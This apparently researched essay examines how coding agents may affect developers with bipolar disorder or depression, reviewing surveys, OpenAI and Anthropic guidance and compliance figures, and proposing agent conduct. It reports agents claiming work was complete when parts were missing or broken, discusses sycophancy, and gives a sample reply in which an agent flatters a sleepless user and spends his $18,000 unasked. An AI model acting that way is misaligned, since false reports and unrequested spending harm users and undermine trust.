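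Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* collects statements from better-known people. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December and spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to agents. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called his own experience "cyber psychosis" and posted that he had been up for 19 hours and went to sleep at 5 a.m. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, couldn't sleep for months after switching to coding agents and eventually needed prescription sleep medication.

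Of these people, only the software engineer Tom Dale claims to have seen something close to mania in others. In a statement that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in February, Dale describes "near-manic episodes" and compulsive use of agents among engineers he had talked to. He gives no numbers and does not describe anyone's symptoms. He also thinks nearly every engineer he has talked to is having some degree of mental health crisis, which suggests he uses clinical terms broadly.

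All these accounts use "psychosis" loosely. Karpathy means months of intense experimenting, and Ronacher mostly complains about bad code and about developers who hype each other up. *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)* (Jiralerspong, 2026), a confession by a self-described "slopaholic", uses the phrase "Pit of Psychosis" in a cartoon. None of these people reports a delusion or a hallucination, and none of the accounts is a diagnosis. They are also unusual users. In a survey by Google's DORA research team, the median respondent had spent two hours with AI on a recent workday, according to a talk published by IT Revolution.

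An anonymous forum post, *New type of LLM psychosis*, comes closest to describing a mood episode. The poster had been very anxious and slept badly in December, which they called "sort of depression". By the time of the post, they were sleeping and eating badly because they wanted to keep programming with an agent, and had stopped taking anxiety medication without asking a doctor. They called this "sort of mania". It could be the start of a hypomanic episode, but stopping some anxiety drugs suddenly can also cause insomnia and agitation, and a short anonymous post isn't enough evidence to identify the cause.

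### What sets coding agents apart

Several developers compare coding agents to slot machines. Rousseau points out that one prompt produces working code and another fails badly. The programmer Steve Yegge makes the same comparison in a post quoted in LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026). The results are unpredictable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 41% said agents often reported that work was complete when parts were missing or broken.

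Unpredictable rewards tend to keep people repeating an action, but nobody seems to have tested whether this explains why people stay up late using coding agents. Research on bipolar disorder suggests that manic symptoms may rise after people attain a goal. If so, an agent that always succeeds might be more dangerous to a vulnerable person than one that often fails, and making agents more reliable would not make them safer, even if using them felt less like gambling.

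Coding agents also remove the points at which programmers used to stop. "Earlier, you'd stop because you got stuck," the founder Bhavin Sheth says in LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026). "Now you just keep moving." Samuel lost sleep even though her agents could work unsupervised. She stayed up to start one more session that could run overnight, and if she woke early, she was too curious about the results to go back to sleep.

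She also ran between four and ten sessions at once, each with up to half a dozen more agents under it. People with racing thoughts have always had more ideas than they had time to pursue, and have had to drop most of them. With parallel agents, they can start on all of them in one evening. Running agents in parallel also requires constant switching between tasks, which is hard even for a healthy developer.

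Coding agents can also be expensive. AI companies often charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, and an agent can use millions of tokens on a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company paid and set no limit. A freelance developer in a manic episode could run up a far larger bill, and might not notice because sending a prompt doesn't feel like spending money.

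A fixed subscription limits the bill but can make users feel pressure to use their whole allowance. Karpathy told an interviewer that he felt "extremely nervous" if he had tokens left near the end of the month. Naz Avo, another founder whom LeadDev interviewed, skipped sleep because he had not used up his daily allowance. Other people stop only when they reach the limit. *Agentphasic sleep* quotes a developer who joked that only hitting his limit could send him to sleep.

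Perhaps the most important difference is that coding agents can act. *My Week of AI Vibe Coding Psychosis* (kedarshashi) describes the writer awake at 3 a.m. on a Wednesday with Claude Fable 5, cancelling business subscriptions because replacements now seem possible to build. The customer database goes first, then the email marketing software, then the community platform. This may have been a sensible way to save money, but a manic person could dismantle a working business in the same way. Agents can also make purchases and write to other people. Ronacher, who maintains public software projects, receives AI-written contributions that took a minute to make and take an hour to review, and some of the senders become agitated when he turns them down. A manic developer could annoy dozens of potential employers in a night.

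Coworkers can catch some of these mistakes, but they are checking less. At the company in He et al.'s study, the share of proposed code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%.

Someone using a coding agent may never mention mood. Daniel R., the invented developer in SODP's teaching case, revealed his grandiose ideas because he was writing a book with a chatbot. If he had been building an app, the transcript might have contained only requests to fix the login page and publish it.

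### Whether code supplies a reality check

Coding offers a protection that conversation lacks, because a faulty program may crash even if the agent has praised it. An overconfident developer can therefore learn of a mistake within minutes. If a chatbot agrees that a user has discovered faster-than-light travel, nothing in the chat proves them both wrong.

A test checks only whether a program does what its author intended. Suppose Østergaard's hypomanic character had asked a coding agent to build his "astro-crypto" company. The agent could write software that calculates the positions of the planets, adjusts the price of the currency to match and takes customers' money. Every test could pass, because the tests would check whether the price follows the planets, not whether anyone should buy the currency. The website would look as professional as a bank's, and he could show it to his family as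 proof that they had been wrong to doubt him.

Even the technical check is weaker than it looks, because the agent often writes both the code and the tests, and the user may not understand either. *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026) surveyed 305 developers for Coddy Tech, a company that offers coding lessons, and found that 71% had released AI-written code they did not fully understand at least once. Ronacher observes that a project like this seems fine as long as nobody inspects the code.

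Activity is a poor guide to progress as well. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With autonomous agents, the number of changes they saved rose by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%. In a study by He and colleagues, output per developer doubled, but the researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplishes. Someone in a hypomanic state who judges the night by how much the agents produced will think it went brilliantly. Time saved is also hard to judge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers its own measurements of time spent on tasks unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

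Whether a project is worth doing depends mostly on other people, such as customers and colleagues. Developers used to need some of these people before they had much to show, and one of them might have questioned the project. An agent lets a developer put that conversation off until the product is finished. There are signs that this is happening among developers in general. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of 119 software professionals surveyed often turned to AI before documentation or colleagues. Ronacher's reality check came only after he had spent two months building tools, when he noticed that he wasn't using them.

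### Data on working hours and sleep

Researchers have used code timestamps to study whether developers who use AI work longer or later. He et al. did this at their company. The analytics firm Multitudes tracked more than 500 developers, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code changes made with and without AI.

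| Source | Measure | Earlier, or without AI | Later, or with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Activity outside working hours | 7% | 11% |
| He and colleagues | Days active per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* | Changes saved outside working hours | 35.8% | 37.2% |
| Multitudes, in Scientific American | Changes saved outside the developer's usual hours | Not given | 19.6% more |

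All three point to somewhat more work at odd hours, but the differences are modest, and the third study found no consistent difference at weekends. The cause may also be pressure from employers. The company in He and colleagues' study had told its engineers to double their output, and the head of Multitudes thinks that such expectations contributed to the longer hours her firm recorded. He and colleagues calculate that additional working days explain at most a fifth of the extra output.

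None of these figures measures sleep. An agent may save a change at 3 a.m. while its user is asleep, and this will happen more often as agents work longer without supervision. The companies that sell coding agents have better data, because they can see when the user last typed. An average across He and colleagues' 802 developers would also hide mania, since only about four of them are likely to have bipolar disorder.

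In Spektor's survey, 43% of developers said they had kept coding with AI after they meant to stop, and 32% said they had delayed or skipped sleep to continue. Spektor classed 41% as "hooked" because they agreed with at least three of four statements, such as one about losing track of time. These statements are not a clinical scale. Programmers also worked through the night long before AI, and the survey has no figures from that period for comparison. Most respondents (61%) thought the rewards outweighed the toll, and only a quarter wished they could cut back.

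De Souza Santos and colleagues asked ten questions based on addiction research, such as how often people had tried and failed to use AI less. On most of them, more than half of the participants answered "often" or "very often". But when asked to imagine a day at work without AI, few described any distress, and 35 of the 119 expected little or no effect. The researchers conclude that addiction-like behaviour is marginal. That may be too reassuring, since people's answers about one imagined day are unlikely to show whether they can stop using AI at midnight. The researchers state that the survey was not a clinical assessment, and it covered all kinds of AI tools, not just agents.

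An observational study at a technology company with 200 employees helps explain how working hours grow. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a Berkeley researcher who spent eight months there and took part in more than 40 interviews, told Laura Counts that people sent prompts during lunch and in the evening and ran several agents at once, often without anyone asking them to. They felt momentum and new ability while working, but some later said they were busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This difference between how people feel at the time and how they judge it later also occurs in hypomania, but these were ordinary employees, so it is not by itself a sign of illness.

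Some results suggest the opposite. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of surveyed developers said AI had reduced the time they spent coding, while 14.5% said it had increased it. However, a developer can spend less time writing code and more time at the computer supervising agents. In *How gen AI affects the value of development work* (2024), Storer found that heavier AI users reported less burnout, but the study predates agents that can work alone for hours.

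### Benefits, including for depressed developers

Most developers like coding agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, 72% that they reduced mental effort, and 72% that they made coding more enjoyable. Alon Sabi, a developer in LeadDev's article on lost sleep, now goes for walks while he thinks about what to build next, because he no longer has to type everything out, but he also goes to bed later.

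Agents make tasks easier to start, which is their most relevant benefit for depression. Some engineers in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft, took on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One finally split a huge test project into five files. The Berkeley researchers likewise saw people revive jobs they had long put off, according to a passage Willison quotes. A depressed developer may have a long list of such jobs, and each one can feel like further evidence of failure. Most of de Souza Santos and colleagues' participants also used AI to feel less uncertain or helpless when they were stuck, which is when a depressed person might otherwise give up for the day.

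No study has tested any of this in people with depression, and they may benefit less because agents replace typing with supervision. Half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said that agents reduced their workload but also that at least five kinds of supervision were very or extremely demanding. The hardest was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Depression impairs concentration, so a depressed developer might find it easy to start the agent but be unable to check its work. If the agent then reports success and the program turns out to be broken, the developer may blame themselves.

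### How enthusiasm differs from hypomania

An enthusiastic developer and a hypomanic one can look alike for a week. Both work late, talk about little besides their work and have big plans. Scientific American's *Mania May Be a Mental Illness in Its Own Right* says that one man's description of his first manic episode sounds like an enviable burst of creative energy.

Sleep is probably the best way to tell hypomania from enthusiasm. A hypomanic person feels rested after a few hours, whereas an enthusiast who goes without sleep gets tired. By this standard, most of the developers' accounts describe enthusiasm. Samuel felt the effects of sleep deprivation and slept for ten hours at the first opportunity. Yegge suddenly falls asleep after long sessions. Chuck, a security architect whom LeadDev interviewed, codes into the early morning and then naps in his car during the workday. Rousseau, by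 contrast, wanted to sleep but couldn't. Such insomnia can accompany mania, but it is also common in people who are merely overstimulated or anxious.

Hypomania also affects more than the project, and it is a change from how the person usually is. Samuel says she often throws herself into new technology, so her absorption was in character. Enthusiasts can also usually stop. When Avo's friends complained that he was never available, he began closing his laptop at six and found his work improved. Hypomania continues after the person stops working, and they may put the same complaint down to jealousy.

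None of these signs is decisive in the first few days, and healthy excitement can lead to an episode. A developer with bipolar disorder who is well may stay up for three nights because a new model is exciting, and the lost sleep could then bring on an episode. For this person, sleeping on the fourth night matters more than knowing whether the first late night was a symptom.

The culture around coding agents makes a change in mood harder to notice. Axios reports that a start-up founder bragged about a technical chief who had not slept in 36 hours. Tan replied that this was unhealthy, "speaking from experience". If people boast about not sleeping and joke about "psychosis", colleagues may mistake a warning sign for dedication. Employers may also reward the developer for working this way. In Spektor's survey, people who used AI for 20 or more hours a week were 74% more likely than lighter users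 to have earned a raise or promotion, and 51% more likely to report burnout.

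## What supportive behaviour consists of

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that mention mania. Both companies want their models to acknowledge a manic user's feelings without agreeing with false beliefs, and to suggest talking to another person. They have tested whether their models follow such rules, but do not seem to have tested whether following them helps people who are ill. The case for any particular behaviour therefore depends mostly on clinical research that did not involve AI, and on experiments with volunteers from the general public.

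### The published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of 27 October 2025 extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. A model must try to recognise signs of mania, and must affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. These requirements have the highest rank, "root", so neither users nor businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can switch them off.

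In OpenAI's example, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels incredible and closer to universal truths. They want the cheapest direct flight to Iceland tomorrow, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". The approved reply acknowledges the energy, points out that the user hasn't slept and may be deciding impulsively, and suggests resting and talking to a professional or a loved one. The unacceptable reply praises the energy and lists cheap flights.

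This is an easy case, because the user supplies several textbook signs of mania in four sentences. The approved reply never mentions the flights, so the user can't tell whether the model refused to search or overlooked the request. It would be better to address the request openly. Withholding the search results protects the user very little, since anyone can find a flight in a minute, and declining to pay for the ticket would protect them more.

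A lower-ranking rule, which users and businesses can override, covers mental health conversations in general. Under it, models should be warm and non-judgemental, and must not diagnose, give unrealistic reassurance or recommend particular medicines. They should also "never change or quit the conversation". That suits a suicidal user, who may feel abandoned if the model changes the subject. But a manic user at three in the morning would be better off ending the conversation soon, so a model needs to be able to suggest stopping for the night.

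OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes describe new guidance on teenagers and on false premises, but no change to the rule on mania. The September 2025 update may matter more for coding agents, because it requires a model to stay within the actions and costs the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and disclose irreversible ones. These requirements could protect a manic user even if the model has not detected a problem, though OpenAI didn't write them for people who are ill.

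*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), the most general guidance Anthropic uses in training, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should not foster reliance that a person would reject on reflection. It also warns against too much caution. A model that always recommended professional help, even when this was not in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

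The Claude app has more specific instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (9 November 2026) tells Claude to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of someone who shows signs of mania without knowing it, and to share its concerns openly. It also tells Claude to put the wellbeing of a person in crisis or distress ahead of the task they have set, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". This describes the danger in hypomania well, but a hypomanic user is usually neither in crisis nor distressed, so the second instruction might not apply to them.

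Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers a more capable model, also forbids Claude to name a diagnosis the user has not disclosed or to speculate about anyone's mental state. This makes it hard for Claude to share concerns about mania. It can do so within these rules only by keeping to what the user has written, for example that they have slept three hours a night since Sunday.

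Both documents instruct Claude to avoid going back over its own earlier behaviour when it raises a concern about someone's mental health, which may be a mistake. In Nicholls and colleagues' tests with the fictional user Lee, the safest models often admitted that earlier replies had misled him. If a chatbot has called a user's plan brilliant for a week, gently changing the subject doesn't retract the praise. A one-sentence admission would probably work better, although the evidence from Lee's case is limited because the conversation was invented and mainly concerned delusions.

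These instructions also reach only people who use Anthropic's website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page notes that updates to the instructions do not apply to the API. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and it dealt with this largely by changing the app's instructions. A company that builds a coding agent on the API would have to write its own instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry is still working towards clear standards for such conversations.

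### What the compliance figures show

OpenAI published three results for the October 2025 update to GPT-5, each combining psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. The last column gives each result as a reduction in unsatisfactory replies.

| Test | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 89% (compliance rose from 27% to 92%) |
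| Estimate from real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |

The 92% is the most impressive figure but also the least independent, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, used them to train the model, and then had an automated grader apply them to its answers. A high score shows that the model learned what OpenAI taught it, even in conversations chosen because models tend to fail them. It cannot show that the guides are right or that replies that follow them help manic users sleep longer.

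Clinicians found a much smaller improvement, 39% rather than 89%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the clinicians' baseline was a different model, but the gap is a good reason not to take the 92% as evidence that the problem is nearly solved. OpenAI also doesn't give the clinicians' absolute rates. If they had disapproved of half of GPT-4o's replies, for example, they would still have disapproved of about 30% of the new model's.

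The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of replies across this category, suicide and emotional reliance. If each clinician approved of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, which would put their agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. Because they disagreed about roughly one reply in four, no model can satisfy all of them, and developers should hesitate to treat any single guide as correct.

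None of these figures is for mania alone. A model could handle delusions very well and still encourage a hypomanic user's plausible business plan. The main limitation also remains in OpenAI's later tools. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which is again the company's own standard.

One of the tests Anthropic grades against its own standards is especially relevant to a mood that rises over many messages. Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models and had newer models continue them as if the newer models had written the earlier replies. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 continued appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. In conversations where Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10%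 of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The low figures exaggerate the problem because Anthropic did not select for conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Still, the company sees "significant room for improvement" and attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to disagree more and found that this could feel excessive to users. Opus seems much better at changing direction when a user mentions suicide than when a user is being flattered, which is the more likely problem in hypomania.

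### Conduct in mania and hypomania

The evidence for particular behaviours varies greatly. In the following tables, "tested" means researchers have compared AI replies with and without the behaviour in an experiment with people. "Clinically grounded" means research or established practice with patients supports the behaviour, but that evidence doesn't involve AI. "Extrapolated" means the behaviour is a reasonable inference from a theory or other evidence.

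| Conduct in mania | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stay warm without endorsing the plan | Tested, in the general public | In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement made people surer they were right, however warm or machine-like the style |
| Write calmly and briefly, without mirroring excitement | Extrapolated | Models follow a user's tone, but nobody has shown that calmer replies lower a user's mood |
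| Avoid arguments | Clinically grounded, weakly | Family conflict predicted worse manic symptoms in some studies and not in others |
| Ask about sleep | Clinically grounded | Patients report disturbed sleep as an early sign more often than anything else |
| Suggest stopping for the night | Clinically grounded | Lost sleep can set off mania, and treating insomnia between episodes reduced relapse |
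| Hold large or irreversible acts | Extrapolated | The losses outlast the episode, but nobody has tested delays imposed by an agent |
| Never encourage stopping medication | Clinically grounded | Patients usually need treatment for at least six months after symptoms end |

An agent can calm its tone and stay as friendly as usual by writing less, dropping exclamation marks and adding no ideas of its own. Staying friendly matters because mania often includes irritability, and a lively chatbot that suddenly turns clinical may provoke an argument. If the user jumps between five projects, the agent can help with one and note down the other four.

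An agent asking about sleep should ask how many hours the user slept last night and whether that is usual for them. "Are you tired?" works less well, because someone who feels rested after three hours will truthfully answer no. The user's usual sleep matters because four hours may be normal for a parent with a newborn but alarming for someone who normally sleeps eight. Since a user who is asked repeatedly will learn to lie, the agent should ask once and take the answer seriously.

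Irreversible acts include spending savings, resigning, deleting a working system and sending a sexual or accusing message. An agent can usually help prepare any of these without carrying it out. A draft resignation letter does no harm until someone sends it, although a polished draft may make sending it more tempting. Waiting one night will stop some impulses but will not outlast a manic episode, so the agent shouldn't treat the end of the delay as permission to act. If the user comes back after another night without sleep, the reason for waiting still applies, and another person's opinion is more useful than a second delay.

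Users who want to stop their medication often have real reasons, such as tremor, weight gain or a feeling that their mind has slowed down. An agent can take these reasons seriously and help the user write them down for their prescriber. It should not agree that the drug is hiding their true self, even if it adds that they should consult their prescriber, as GPT-4o did with Lee, because the user could easily remember only the agreement.

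With a hypomanic user, the agent will usually have less evidence of an episode. It can still ask about sleep, suggest a stopping time and refuse to carry out transactions that would empty the user's bank account. It has no reason to delay ordinary work.

### Conduct in depression

| Conduct in depression | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge pain without endorsing hopelessness | Clinically grounded | Cognitive therapy questions hopeless conclusions while taking the distress seriously |
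| Offer one small step | Clinically grounded | Behavioural activation reduces depression, even when lay workers deliver it |
| Move from "why am I like this?" to "what next?" | Clinically grounded | Rumination prolongs depression, and a therapy that targets it exists |
| Give reassurance once, without repeating it on demand | Extrapolated | Relief is brief and makes people likelier to ask again |
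| Suggest contacting a particular friend or relative | Extrapolated | Users who remembered such a suggestion were likelier to have contacted someone, but this was a survey |
| Respond directly to signs of suicidal thinking | Clinically grounded | Asking about suicide is standard clinical practice |

If a user writes that they have ruined everything and that it will never get better, an agent can reply that this sounds exhausting and that it is sorry tonight is so bad. It should not agree that it may be too late. Cheerful replies also fail, because they make the user feel that nobody has listened. OpenAI lists a reply about the "many great things in life to live for" as a violation. The best evidence against hopelessness is often something the user mentioned earlier, such as a sister's visit last week that went better than they had feared.

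The next step has to be small enough for the person to take today, and the agent has to leave it to them. For example, a coding agent might repair the broken parts of a neglected project and leave its owner one easy change to make and save.

The companies differ somewhat on how long a model should just listen. OpenAI wants it to help the user feel heard instead of focusing on fixing the problem. Anthropic warns against reflecting a user's words back in ways that amplify negative feelings. Both are sensible at different times. In the first few minutes, the user needs to know that the agent has understood. By the third hour on the same failure, more reflection is probably making the rumination worse, and the agent could point out that they have discussed the problem several times and ask what would make tomorrow morning slightly easier.

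OpenAI's examples err on the side of caution about suicide. When a user writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the approved reply expresses concern and suggests a crisis line without naming any shops. The user may only want to tie down a mattress for a house move, but this reply would delay them by just a minute or two, while naming a shop could contribute to a suicidal user's death.

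In its November instructions, Anthropic tells Claude, without explaining why, to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a crisis, and to express concern and offer resources instead. A chatbot can't do much with the answers to a clinical checklist, and a series of questions may feel like an interrogation. But if the model asks nothing, it has to guess whether "I can't do this any more" refers to a job or to being alive. Asking once, plainly, whether the person is thinking of killing themselves seems better than either a checklist or a guess. The agent should then stay in the conversation and help the person reach someone. Anthropic lets Claude end some abusive chats but tells it not to when a user may be at imminent risk.

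Agents should sometimes encourage delay during depression too. A user who wants to resign because they feel useless may see the job differently in a month, so the agent should suggest waiting before sending the resignation letter, much as it would in mania. If someone who has been low for weeks suddenly feels wonderful after working all night, the agent should suggest sleep before it celebrates the change in mood.

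### Mixed states and users who are well

In a mixed state, a person's energy can hide their despair. Someone who has rebuilt half an app by four in the morning looks productive, so an agent might overlook their remark that the app is the last thing they will leave behind. The agent should respond as it would in severe depression, by stopping work on the app, asking about suicide and helping the person contact someone straight away. It should also hold off on irreversible actions, as it would in mania. It should not give the usual encouragement to get moving, because the person already has the energy to act on a suicidal thought. These recommendations are extrapolated from the high rate of suicidal thoughts in mixed states and from practice in depression and mania.

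People with bipolar disorder are well about half the time, and during those periods they need nothing special from an agent by default. If they ask a detailed question about lithium, the agent should answer it in full. If they want to start a company, it should help without reminding them of their diagnosis. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and a diagnosis does not remove that right.

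An agent that knows a user has bipolar disorder could offer, once, to schedule long jobs so that nobody needs to be awake for the results. This is the only adjustment worth offering. It is an extrapolation from the research on sleep loss, and the user may prefer not to hear it. Researchers should ask people with bipolar disorder what they want an agent to do when it knows their diagnosis, because the answer probably varies a lot.

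### A launch at three in the morning

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Thursday a man asks a coding agent to launch his new company's website and spend his savings of $18,000 on advertising. He mentions that he has slept about eight hours in total since Monday and has never felt better. The agent has built the site with him over those three nights and has access to his hosting and advertising accounts. A destabilising reply might read:

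> This is incredible! Most teams need months for what you've done in three nights. The site is live, and I've put the full $18,000 into the campaign so you'll be everywhere by breakfast. While you're in the zone, shall I write to some investors?

A supportive reply could be about as friendly:

> The site works, and I've saved everything. You can open a private preview tomorrow. I haven't published the site or spent any money. You've slept about eight hours since Monday, and I couldn't get the $18,000 back once the ads had run. I'd like to wait to launch the site or make the payment until you've had a full night's sleep and gone over the budget with someone you trust. Is it unusual for you to sleep this little? If it is, I'd like you to call your doctor in the morning, even if you feel great. This is a good place to stop for tonight.

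The first reply attributes his success to sleeplessness. The second truthfully confirms that the site works, which he has a right to know. Even that news might raise his mood a little, if research on goal attainment applies here, but hiding it would be dishonest.

Saving the user's work removes a legitimate reason to stay up. They may be afraid of losing their thread, and a private preview gives them something to return to. If their mood crashes next week and they delete the whole project in disgust, they can also recover it from the saved copy.

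The agent delays both launching the site and paying for the advertising, but delaying the payment matters far more. The user can take a website down, although customers or his employer may already have seen it. The advertising money could be gone within hours. If he explains that a client is expecting the site at nine, the agent could reasonably publish it without any advertising, or with a budget he can afford to lose.

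A supportive agent tells a manic user exactly what it has not done. It doesn't pretend that an advertising service is down, even if that would avoid an argument and might get him to bed. If he discovered the lie, he would have good reason to distrust everything else the agent had told him about sleep and money. Some manic people are already suspicious of those around them.

The agent's reasons are facts that he supplied or can check. It doesn't diagnose him or argue about whether the company is a good idea, which he could debate all night. It asks whether such short sleep is unusual for him, because he knows this and the agent doesn't. It suggests calling a doctor "even if you feel great" because he would otherwise see feeling great as a reason not to call.

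The first reply ends by offering another exciting task, while the second ends the session. Many chatbots have often ended replies by offering more. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of its ChatGPT models, to use fewer teasing phrases such as "If you want…". For most users such offers are a matter of taste, but for this man, one more could keep him up another night.

The user may well insist that it is his money. The agent can agree, decline to move it tonight, and stop arguing. He can still log in to the advertising service and set up the campaign by hand, so he is no worse off than before coding agents existed. That would take perhaps half an hour, during which he might reconsider or fall asleep. Nobody has tested whether manic users wait in this situation or open another agent.

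### Advance plans

A person can write an advance plan while well, for use if an episode starts. Such a plan has two advantages over an agent's own judgement. The person knows their early warning signs better than any model does, and they choose the response while they are well enough to judge it.

The best evidence for planning ahead comes from a trial that Perry and colleagues published in 1999. They recruited 69 people with bipolar disorder who had relapsed within the past year, from four English NHS trusts. All received routine care, and about half also had seven to twelve individual sessions with a research psychologist, who taught them to identify their early symptoms and seek treatment promptly. According to the review *Psychosocial treatment and interventions for bipolar disorder*, over 18 months the trained patients went significantly longer before their first manic relapse (P = 0.008),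 had fewer manic relapses and functioned better socially. The training had no effect on depressive relapses.

The trial was small, and the control group did not get the same amount of attention from a psychologist. According to the review, none of the studies of this kind of education used an adequate placebo. But later evidence also supports the approach. *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder* (Lobban, Gamble and colleagues, 2007) cites a Cochrane review which found that training people to recognise and manage early warning signs delayed relapse, improved social functioning and reduced hospital admissions.

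A computer can deliver some of this training. *Assessing Feasibility and Acceptability of Web-Based Enhanced Relapse Prevention for Bipolar Disorder* reports a trial in which 96 people received either a web-based programme alongside their usual treatment or a place on a waiting list. Participants found the programme highly acceptable, and 76% were still answering the researchers' questions after 48 weeks. The trial mainly tested whether a larger one was feasible, so its results are weak evidence about relapse.

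No one seems to have tested an advance plan carried out by an AI agent. A user might write something like this while well, ideally with their clinician:

> I have bipolar disorder. My early signs are sleeping under five hours two nights running, planning a new company, and writing to people I used to work with. If you notice two of these, tell me that I asked you to point them out. For the next three days, don't publish anything or spend more than $100 for me, and don't start new work after 11 p.m. Remind me to call my sister and my nurse. If I ask you to cancel this plan, wait three days first.

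The last sentence is the hardest to implement. A hypomanic user will probably feel well and tell the agent to ignore the plan. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a later instruction from a user normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so a plan saved as an ordinary preference could stop applying when the person needs it. OpenAI's rule on mania would still apply, but it does not cover the sister or the $100.

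Developers could solve this by making the plan a product setting that outranks ordinary messages. The user could tighten it immediately, but looser settings would take effect only after a few days. Askell and colleagues recommend a similar asymmetry for a different purpose. They want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

A plan can also go wrong. An instruction like "tell me to slow down if I get excited" would apply to ordinary excitement, such as over a birthday, so the warning signs should be specific and unusual for that person. The plan can become outdated as circumstances change, since five hours' sleep can have a different cause after the birth of a child. A controlling partner might write or change the plan, so the user needs a private way to review it while well. The plan won't help if the user switches to an agent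 that has never seen it.

The biggest limitation is that Perry and colleagues taught patients to get treatment quickly, and prompt treatment may have produced much of the benefit in the trial. An agent can point out the signs and delay the payment, but it cannot prescribe anything, and a reminder to call the nurse is of little use if the nurse has no appointment for five weeks. The training also had no effect on depression, which is another reason for modest expectations. Depression may develop too gradually for the same kind of plan to work.

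### Autonomy, stigma and mistaken concern

A person with bipolar disorder has the same right as anyone else to spend their savings badly. Askell and colleagues write that people see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe. Some people also look back on a hypomanic period as the time when they did their best work, and an agent that always held them back would have hindered that work.

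But a person's wishes can conflict, so an agent that respects them still has to decide which to follow. The man with $18,000 may have spent ten years saving it and may want it back next month. Askell and colleagues judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and the same test is useful here. An advance plan can show what the person would endorse, because they have already reflected. Without one, the agent has to guess, so it should restrict the person as little as possible. Waiting overnight before making a payment itself is easier to justify than locking his account or hiding information from him.

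Hospitals sometimes place much stricter limits on manic patients. Shah and Morrin's patient was banned from using ChatGPT, but his doctors had assessed his capacity to decide. An agent cannot examine anyone, and its users cannot appeal its decisions to a tribunal, so it has much less authority than a doctor to override a refusal.

This defence of a short delay assumes that the user can still act without the agent, so it is weaker the more people run their lives and businesses through agents. If an agent pays a company's staff, an overnight hold on all payments could hurt employees. A hold should cover unusual new commitments but not regular ones, and the user should always be able to act manually.

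An agent can stigmatise users who disclose a diagnosis. If disclosure makes the agent slower and more patronising, people will stop disclosing, and the agent will lose the most useful fact about their risk. Developers can avoid much of this by having agents respond to circumstances instead of diagnoses. An agent should ask the same question of anyone who wants it to spend most of their savings after three nights of very little sleep, whether or not they have ever seen a psychiatrist. A diagnosis would then change the agent's behaviour only in ways the person has requested.

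A model can't reliably tell mania from caffeine, jet lag, a deadline or a good week by reading text, and OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid their models to diagnose. Most supportive behaviour doesn't require a diagnosis. For example, sleeping before making a large payment is also good advice for someone who has had too much caffeine. The agent still makes a judgement when it decides to become calmer or ask about sleep, and it will sometimes be wrong. It can reduce the offence by referring to what the user has told it and by accepting correction. As a safeguard, Anthropic instructs Claude not to treat ordinary disagreement with it as a sign that the user is losing touch with reality.

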